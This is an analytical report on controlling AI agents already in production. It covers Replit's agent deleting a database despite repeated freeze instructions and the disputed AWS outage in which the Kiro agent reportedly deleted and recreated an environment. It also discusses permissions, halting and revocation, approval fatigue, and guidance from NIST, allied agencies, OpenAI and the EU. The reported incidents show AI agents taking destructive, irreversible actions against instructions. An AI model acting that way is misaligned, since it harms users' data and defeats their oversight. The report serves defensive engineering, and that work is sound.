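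Replit states in its current documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database and reads production data from a read-only copy. The agent can still affect production indirectly, because it can change the structure of the development database, and publishing the app applies those changes to production. Replit flags any that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename, publishing drops the column's data. The main safeguard is therefore the user's attention, although Replit also lets customers restore production to an earlier point, up to 7 or 28 days back depending on their plan.

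Replit describes the restriction for databases it manages, so a team whose app uses another provider's database has to check what the agent can do there. Older apps also took longer to separate, and some copied apps shared a database with the original until Replit shut those databases down in June 2026, nearly eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

### Amazon's outage and the argument about its cause

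In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had been involved in a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment." The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the user, with the same permissions, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval.

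Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The outage was limited to one region and one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. No customer had contacted Amazon about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless the user configures it differently. In its published reply, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment.

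The two sides also disagree about whether a second incident affected AWS. GeekWire reported that Amazon called that claim false and that a spokesperson later said the incident had happened elsewhere in the company.

After the December outage, Amazon introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production systems. Peer review is an ordinary remedy for human error, so these measures fit Amazon's account just as well as the newspaper's, although The Decoder finds them hard to reconcile with Amazon's. The Stack more usefully points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

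The dispute has little effect on which control a security team should choose, because removing permission to delete the environment from the engineer's role would have prevented the outage in either version. Amazon argues that any tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. That is a good reason to put the limit on the role or the environment, where it applies to people and tools alike. The newspaper's account adds a reason to give the agent fewer permissions than the engineer.

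The answer would matter more for estimating how often such outages will happen. If agents choose drastic repairs more often than engineers do, a role that was acceptable for a person may be too broad for an agent. Amazon said it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but its public reply includes no figures.

A later outage in Amazon's retail business shows the value of limits that apply to both people and agents. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, according to an Amazon statement that *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates to 11 March. Amazon concluded that its systems had let the engineering team's error have a broader impact than it should have. Removing the AI tool's permissions would not have helped, because a person took the action.

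### Why an instruction is not a limit

Lemkin warned the agent eleven times not to change anything. The warnings became part of the model's input and made some outputs less likely, but they did not change the database's permissions. If the model produces a deletion command despite such a warning, the harness sends it to the database, which checks only whether the agent's credential may delete data.

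Even an agent that respected a freeze in 99.9% of its commands would break it about three times in 3,000 commands, and one of those could be a deletion. To enforce the freeze, Replit would have had to withdraw the credential's permission to change the database until the freeze was over. The same command would then have returned an error regardless of what the model had read. SaaStr says that Replit's architecture gave users no way to do this at the time.

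Permissions, isolation, network limits and approval at the affected system are enforced controls, meaning software outside the model applies them to every request. Classifiers that look for malicious text and second models that review commands are probabilistic controls, which catch only some bad actions.

| Control | Replit's deletion | The AWS outage, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the agent | Failed | No instruction reported |
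| A second model reviews each command | Might have caught it | Might have caught it |
| A credential that can't delete live systems | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Isolated copy for the agent's work | Would have kept live data out of reach | Would have confined the deletion to the copy |
| Limits on outside connections | No effect | Probably no effect |
| Approval at the affected system | Would have made the command wait for Lemkin | Would have made the command wait for a second engineer |

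The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, recommends placing enforced controls outside the agent's reasoning, where text in its input cannot override them. It also recommends adding probabilistic controls, since strict limits alone may make an agent less useful. For example, a permission that blocks refunds above $100 would still allow a $90 refund to a customer who never bought anything, but a second model may flag it.

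An enforced control can still have the wrong settings. If Amazon's account is correct, the engineer's role in December was enforced but allowed too much. Unlike permissions, approval also depends on a person reading the command carefully, which software can't enforce even if it makes the command wait.

### How much of this has anyone measured?

Several recent publications offer reference architectures, which are general designs for other organisations to copy. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) presents one for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. Like the Copilot threat model, the design assumes the worst case, in which an attacker can steer everything the agent does.

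One of its example rules forbids agents from deleting running programs or reducing a program's copies to zero. Ordinary Kubernetes permissions can't express the second restriction, because they can only allow or forbid all changes to the number of copies. Kubernetes itself checks the rule on each request that carries the agent's identity, so the rule also applies to anyone who steals the agent's token. This follows from where the check happens, so it doesn't need an experiment. Podala Narasimha supports the other claims with four worked attack scenarios, and reports no measurements of attack success or of how much the design slows an agent.

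Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, built and measured the part of the design that decides whether to allow an action. Each decision took less than ten microseconds, and in every trial an agent acting for someone else received no more authority than it should have. At that speed, 1,000 decisions would add at most a hundredth of a second to a run, not counting the time to carry out each decision or any wait for a person. Tallam argues for the design's four main guarantees but does not formally prove them, and has not yet tested the whole system with a live agent.

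There are therefore strong arguments in principle for enforced controls, but little evidence of how well such controls work in a company. None of these publications measures how often companies set permissions correctly, which is the step Amazon says went wrong.

### Adding controls without stopping the work

A team that inherits a working agent can add controls in an order that leaves the riskiest changes for last:

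1. Make it possible to halt the agent, and test this.
2. Give the agent its own machine credential.
3. Run new rules in record-only mode.
4. Remove permissions that the agent doesn't use.
5. Require approval for irreversible actions.
6. Enforce the recorded rules one at a time.

The order shouldn't delay an obvious repair. If an agent that only needs test data can delete live customer records, the company should cut that access on the first day.

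The agent needs its own credential because the team can't narrow a shared one without also restricting the person who uses it. Separate credentials also let investigators tell the agent's actions from the engineer's. When an agent works for a user, Podala Narasimha recommends that each system allow only what both of them may do:

effective permissions = the user's permissions ∩ the agent's permissions

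The agent would then not inherit the extra permissions of an engineer whose role is broader than expected. If the engineer is allowed to delete an environment but the agent is not, the agent's request to delete it fails.

In record-only mode, software logs the actions that a new rule would have blocked but lets them proceed. Podala Narasimha's sample policy sets Kubernetes to both deny and record forbidden requests, and a team can start with recording alone. Suppose a company's bookkeeping agent matches supplier invoices with payments, and the team wants to forbid changes to paid invoices. In two weeks, the rule matches 60 actions, of which 57 come from a nightly job that adds payment references and three are mistakes. Enforcing the rule immediately would have broken the nightly job, so the team lets the agent fill in that one field, checks the rule again and then enforces it.

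Record-only mode offers no protection, so the team should set an end date for it. It also can't show how the agent will react to a refusal, because the agent never receives one. The agent may stop, repeat the request hundreds of times or look for another tool that does the same thing. The team should test this in a copy of the system before enforcing the rule.

### Halting a run and revoking access

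A company needs to be able to both halt an agent's run and revoke its access. Halting the run stops the agent's next step but leaves its credential working, and revoking the credential does not stop the run.

| Measure | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the run | The agent's model calls and tool calls | The credential still works, a scheduler may restart the agent, and submitted jobs may finish |
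| Revoke the credential | New requests that use it | The run continues with any other credentials, and tokens already issued may work until they expire |

Neither measure necessarily cancels a job that another system has already accepted. If an agent starts a 20-minute deletion of a cloud environment, someone may have to cancel it in the cloud service itself. So the team needs a list of the places where the agent can start long jobs or other agents.

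Whether the team should first revoke the agent's credential or halt its run depends on the problem. If someone has stolen the credential, the team should revoke it first, because the thief can use it without the agent. If the agent is making mistakes, halting the run is usually faster, and revoking the credential afterward prevents a restart from causing more damage.

Stopping an agent halfway can also do harm. If it has deleted an environment but not yet recreated it, halting the run leaves customers without one. Tallam's design therefore includes responses other than allowing or blocking an action, such as pausing the agent, narrowing its permissions, passing the decision to a person or rolling back a completed change. The team can prepare by writing down how to restore each system the agent can change.

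A rehearsal should measure the time from the stop order to the last action in the affected system's log. If the agent's screen goes blank after two seconds but its requests continue for ten minutes, the stopping time is ten minutes.

### Sixty permissions, fourteen in use

Suppose the bookkeeping agent holds 60 permissions, and the logs show that it used 14 of them in the past 90 days.

| Type of permission | Held | Used in 90 days | Unused |
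|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 40 | 11 | 29 |
| Change | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Delete | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 14 | 46 |

Removing the 46 unused permissions cuts the total by 77%, though that figure is a poor measure of risk. The main benefit is that neither a faulty run nor a thief with the agent's key can delete financial records any more. The agent also loses access to 29 kinds of data, which may include payroll. A faulty run or a thief could still mark an invoice as ready for payment, because that is one of the three changes the agent makes regularly.

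The team reviews the logs for July to September and removes the permissions in October. On 31 December, the agent tries to close the year's accounts and carry the balances into the new year. The task needs two of the 12 change permissions that the agent had not used, so it fails on an evening when few people are at work.

A 90-day log that starts at a random time of year has about a 75% chance (275 / 365) of missing a job that runs once a year. It can even miss a quarterly job. If one runs on 30 September and 31 December, a log from 1 October to 29 December contains neither run. Thirteen months of logs would be better. Where they don't exist, the team can ask the agent's owner about annual work and search the agent's instructions and schedules for dates.

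The finance manager approves a grant of the two permissions from 18:00 on 31 December to 06:00 on 1 January, after which the permission system removes them automatically. Restoring them permanently would also fix the year-end task, but it would leave them open to misuse all year rather than for 12 of its 8,760 hours. The team tests the task on a copy of the accounts in early December, while there is still time to find any other missing permission.

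Tallam similarly builds expiry dates into permissions. The Frontier Model Forum calls temporary permissions promising but lists them as an open research question, because they are awkward for frequent tasks. Granting a permission once a year takes the finance manager a few minutes. If the agent needed it every morning, a permanent permission that is as narrow as possible would be better.

Removing unused permissions solves only part of the problem. Replit's agent had good reason to delete tables during development, so a usage log would probably have listed deletion as a permission in use, and the agent would have kept it. Replit had to separate its development and production databases so that the agent could delete tables only in development.

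### When people approve everything

Approval works best when few actions need it. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), a developer on Amazon's Kiro team describes an agent that investigates faults through read-only AWS accounts. Reads make up 96.9% of its tool calls, and the team can require approval for the rest. If such an agent made 2,000 calls a day and each approval took two minutes, approving every call would take about 67 hours of work a day, compared with about two hours for only the 62 calls that aren't reads.

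Reads of sensitive data need limits, because an agent could send a customer's data to a stranger, and nobody can undo that. Somarouthu calls reads safe and reversible, but this is true only of the system the agent reads from.

Too many requests also lead to approval fatigue, in which people approve without reading, as the expense agent's reviewers might have. According to a conference slide published by USENIX, human review of AI suggestions doesn't work because people rubber-stamp them, but the slide includes no measurements. The Frontier Model Forum considers human approval an important safeguard but leaves open whether prompts that people click through create an "illusion of oversight".

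A company can measure how often its own reviewers catch bad requests by adding 20 that they ought to refuse, with the commands disconnected so that a wrong approval does nothing. If the reviewers approve 12 of them, they have caught 40%, and the company should treat approval as a weak control until that improves. Every request should show its effect on the system, such as "delete 1,206 customer records", because the agent's own explanation may be wrong. When most requests turn out to be harmless, like a behaviour monitor's false alarms, the company should replace some of them with fixed rules.

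Making more actions reversible also helps. If a deletion only hides the data for seven days, and the agent can't shorten that period, the company has time to recover the data after a mistaken approval. Podala Narasimha similarly recommends that agents propose changes through a code repository, which gives each change a reviewer, a history and a way to undo it.

### The agent that earns too much to restrict

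The owner of a profitable agent will often ask for an exemption from controls, since the delays they cause are easier to see than the accidents they prevent. Companies can add to the pressure by setting targets for AI use. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. A manager who has to meet such a target has less reason to welcome controls that slow the tools down, though the target doesn't prove that anyone skipped a check because of it.

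Exempting the most profitable agents tends to remove controls where they matter most, since an agent often earns more because it can reach more customers, money or systems. The team can make the choice clearer by calculating a break-even point. If a control costs an agent's owner $20,000 a year in delays and would prevent a $5 million accident, it pays for itself when the chance of that accident in a year is above 0.4% (20,000 / 5,000,000). The true chance may be unknown, but an owner who wants an exemption has to argue that it is below 0.4%, and 90 days without an accident can't show that.

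The person who grants the exemption should also be accountable for the loss. A sales department may receive all the profit from an agent while the rest of the company pays for an outage, so the department's manager shouldn't decide alone. An exemption also needs an end date, like the year-end permissions, and should cover only one rule. There may be a good case for letting a sales agent send quotes without approval, but that doesn't justify letting it delete the customer database.

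## What official guidance says about agents already running

Most official advice on agents assumes that the reader has not yet deployed one. The fullest example is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with two US agencies, CISA and the NSA, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. A security team that inherits an agent can still use much of this advice, but it is arranged by project stage, and most of those stages are already over.

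### Five groups of risk and three kinds of reader

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five groups and illustrate each with an invented organisation.

| Risk group | Main concern | The agencies' example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Too much access, or a stolen identity | An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a procurement agent's broad access to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | Unvetted components, and permissions checked only at start-up | A support agent keeps relying on an old authorisation after an attacker compromises its scheduling component |
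| Behaviour | Unintended shortcuts, misread goals and manipulation | A user outside the IT group asks a patching agent to clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes them |
| Structure | Failures that spread between agents and tools | Agents pass vague subtasks around until the system strains, then one of them picks a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Actions that nobody can trace to a cause | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and the logs are in fragments |

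In the procurement example, the organisation checked the agent's permissions at launch but not again after other agents came to trust its output. A team without a design-time review may therefore not be as far behind as it thinks.

The advice has four parts. The design part is mainly for developers, the development part is for developers and vendors, and the deployment and operation parts are for vendors and operators. A company that rents an agent is an operator, and the agencies suggest that it use the design and development parts when choosing a product. The company with the expense agent is both developer and operator, even though its developers have left.

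In the design part, the agencies recommend keeping a trusted registry, regularly comparing it with the live agents, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't listed. An operator who reads only the two parts meant for operators will miss this advice, although a company with unknown agents needs it more than almost anything else in the document.

### What a team can still apply

| The agencies' advice | Can a team apply it late? | Main difficulty |
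|---|---|---|
| Compare the registry with the live agents | Yes | The team needs an inventory first |
| Reduce privileges to the minimum | Yes | Rare tasks may fail |
| Require a person's approval for high-impact actions | Yes | The affected system has to be able to hold the action |
| Keep agents from writing to their logs | Yes | Older entries remain doubtful |
| Deny access to unlisted agents | In part | An agent that uses an employee's login looks like the employee |
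| Model threats before deployment | In part | The team can recover the agent's paths but not always its purpose |
| Increase access and autonomy in phases | In part | The agent already has full access |
| Look for departures from normal behaviour | In part | "Normal" may include an old fault |
| Monitor the agent's internal processes | In part | A vendor may not reveal them |
| Define explicit control flows that bound the agent's planning | Rarely | Someone has to rebuild the harness |
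| Make the agent prove that its code is unmodified | Rarely | Both the agent and the systems it calls must support this |
| Train the agent in simulations of abuse | No | Only whoever trains the model can do it |

Denying access to unlisted agents is risky as a first step. At the company that had approved 300 agents and found 18,000, such a rule could have cut off up to 17,700 of them in one day, including coding tools that developers were using. The company would need to decide what to do about most of those agents first, then run the rule in record-only mode before enforcing it.

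The agencies advise starting an agent with little access, expanding that access as evaluations justify it, and removing access after failures. The CV agent started with all its access, so a phased rollout has to begin by taking some away. Its team could remove the scripting tool and let the agent save summaries only to a folder that recruiters open. If the recruiters find no serious errors for two weeks, the agent could message hiring managers again. File conversion could return last, in an isolated environment with no network connection. Unlike a new agent, this one already has users, so the recruiters will notice every function they lose.

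The agencies recommend threat modelling when an organisation is planning a deployment. In a later chapter on future risks, they also recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering that they describe as suitable for "notional or operational systems". An analyst lists the losses to avoid and draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. The analyst then identifies when taking an action, not taking it or taking it at the wrong time would cause a loss, and looks for reasons why that could happen.

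For the expense agent, one such action is approving a claim, which causes a loss if the stored policy is out of date. The Friday reviewer's feedback comes too late to stop the payment. Neither problem needs an attacker, so STPA suits the failures that fitted poorly into STRIDE and OWASP's Top 10. The team that rebuilt the expense agent's threat model had already taken STPA's first step by starting with four effects that would matter to the company.

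### OpenAI's guide starts with what is running

OpenAI published its guide for security leaders in August 2026, three months after the agencies. Its closing checklist begins with an inventory of pilot and production agents that records each one's owner, business purpose, systems, data and possible actions. The next step is to rank the agents by blast radius. OpenAI also recommends modelling threats to "a new or existing agent" one piece at a time, starting with its credentials, the environment it runs in, the gateways that check its requests, and its tools. A team can begin this without a complete diagram.

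OpenAI advises teams to review an agent before any increase in its access or autonomy. They should write down how the agent could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions and which actions need approval. The same applies when a tool changes. For example, an update may let a connector write data it could previously only read, and OpenAI advises blocking the new action until its owner has reviewed it.

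This works well for an agent that starts with little access. An inherited agent may already have more access than it needs, so it would never request more and trigger the review. The expense agent's service account could change employees' bank details from the start. Ranking the agents by blast radius should reveal this, but only if someone looks up the account's role. It would be safer to treat every inherited permission as a new request that the agent's owner has to justify.

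Permissions also can't define the task. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount are within its limits, so a spending cap wouldn't catch the renewal, even though nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract. The owner of an inherited agent has to write down which commitments are outside its task, and the payment system has to hold those for a person to review.

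OpenAI sells agents, so it gains if companies decide they can use them widely. It also gains from the principle, stated early in the guide, that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome. When a provider runs the agent, OpenAI makes the provider responsible for securing the service and keeping customers separate from one another. The customer decides who may use the agent, what data it gets and when a person must approve its actions. This division is sensible, but the ServiceNow case showed that it does little to protect customers who don't know which settings matter.

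### What NIST has published so far

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose security standards many other organisations adopt, asked for comments on agent security in January 2026 in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. According to Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, commenters widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that security concerns are holding back adoption. They also widely agreed that the basic principles of cyber security still apply but that current practices need adapting. They asked the government for implementation guidance, help with sharing information, and standards.

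According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the most common position in the filings, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new one. This position is reasonable, and it also suits large companies that have already organised their compliance around those frameworks.

One gap in the guidance is how to give an agent only the privileges it needs. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February 2026 concept paper, asks how anyone can do this when the agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". A team with a running agent is in a better position than its designers were, because logs show which permissions the agent has used. But they don't show which ones it will need later, such as on 31 December in the bookkeeping example. Logs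 also help less with two other questions the paper asks, which are how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources and whether the user is entitled to see the combined answer.

NIST also plans control overlays for agents. An overlay adapts its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to one kind of system, so that a team doesn't have to choose from the whole catalogue. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. As of 20 October 2026, both were still proposals, and the only outline available for download was for predictive AI. The title says "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September tells federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". Anyone searching for new federal guidance on AI agents should also search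 for "SI agents".

NIST's identity guidance is further along. In August, NIST criticised several practices that are common with inherited agents, according to the Japanese trade press article *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* (@IT). People share their own credentials with agents, which makes it hard to establish who acted. API keys stay valid for too long. Agents on laptops run with the user's full account, which makes them hard to track in a central identity register. NIST also warned about approval fatigue and described an alternative. A person approves a "flight plan" of permitted actions in advance, and software stops the agent if it departs from the plan.

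Two months later, Booth and colleagues from NIST and the research organisation MITRE set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should be recorded in a log it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and it has yet to publish its practical guide. For now, a team can use the principles to decide what to improve, but it would be unfair to fail an old agent for not meeting all ten.

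*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA also published in October 2026, lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but they "may also apply to deployers". The definition of a control incident covers significant actions that break the operator's policies or controls and that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. The Replit deletion seems to fit, since the agent broke a freeze and no attacker was involved, but EchoLeak doesn't, because an attacker wrote the instructions. A company that copied the definition into its own response plan would need a second definition for prompt injection and stolen tokens.

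In the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The agencies include a practice on coordinating with affected parties, but that is a task for whoever was running the agent. If someone else's agent entered a company's systems, the company would have to rely on its own logs and access controls, much as Drift's customers did.

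### Which duties are law

Everything described so far is advice. The EU AI Act is law, and it binds companies that merely use an AI system, which it calls deployers, but most of their duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so the CV agent may be high-risk, though an agent that only checks expense claims probably isn't.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must also tell workers before using such a system on them. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*,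 2026). The Act's bans on certain uses, such as inferring employees' emotions at work in most circumstances, have applied to deployers since February 2025.

Article 111 gives further relief to agents already in service. The high-risk rules generally cover a system that was in use before they took effect only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities have a separate deadline. A company could therefore keep an old hiring agent outside the rules by leaving it unchanged, which gives the company little incentive to improve it. If someone later replaces the model or adds tools, the company will need a record of the earlier design to argue that the change was minor. A company that built the agent itself may also count as its provider, with heavier duties than a deployer has.

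In the United States, an executive order of December 2020 told most federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year, and Congress later put a similar requirement into law. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed 20 of these inventories in 2023 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in most of them. Those inventories predate today's agents. They also count uses rather than installations, so a single entry for "coding assistance" could stand for thousands of agents, and an agency could meet the requirement without knowing what is running on its laptops.

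### Low-risk work only, or wider use under controls

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Many companies have already exceeded that limit. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of the agents retrieved confidential data. The agencies acknowledge that agents increasingly support critical work, and they recommend safeguards for high-stakes actions, such as requiring both agreement among several agents and a person's approval. Those safeguards would have little purpose if everyone observed the limit, so the limit makes most sense as advice about new deployments, and the safeguards as advice for organisations that have already gone beyond it.

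OpenAI sets no such limit. It advises companies to restrict an agent's access while they are still building confidence, and to allow more once they have evidence that the restrictions work.

Neither document has a procedure for a sensitive agent that is already in service, but each suggests an approach. The agencies put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, and suggest considering simpler solutions, including dropping low-value tasks. For the expense agent, a conventional program might settle 150 of the 200 daily claims by fixed rules, while the agent reads the receipts for the other 50 and a clerk decides those claims. At six minutes per claim, the clerk would work five hours a day on them, compared with 20 hours if clerks handled every claim. OpenAI's approach would leave the decisions with the agent and have the finance system limit payments. It would also require a written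 record of who responds to an incident, how to stop the agent and what has to happen before it can resume.

The disagreement is largely about whether risk depends on the task or on the harm still possible after controls are in place. OpenAI's view fits payments better, because the finance system can cap them whatever the agent does, and the company can recover most wrong payments from its own employees. A payment task with a low enough cap may also count as low-risk by the agencies' standard, since they advise classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

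The agencies' view is stronger when an agent handles sensitive data. OpenAI itself points out that approving an outgoing message doesn't undo the sensitive read behind it or prevent disclosure by another route. The expense agent doesn't need employees' bank details, so the company can remove them and keep the agent. But a hospital agent that summarises patients' medical records can't work without them. If the hospital can't control which outside text reaches that agent and where its output goes, it should take the agent out of service, even if the agent has never leaked anything.
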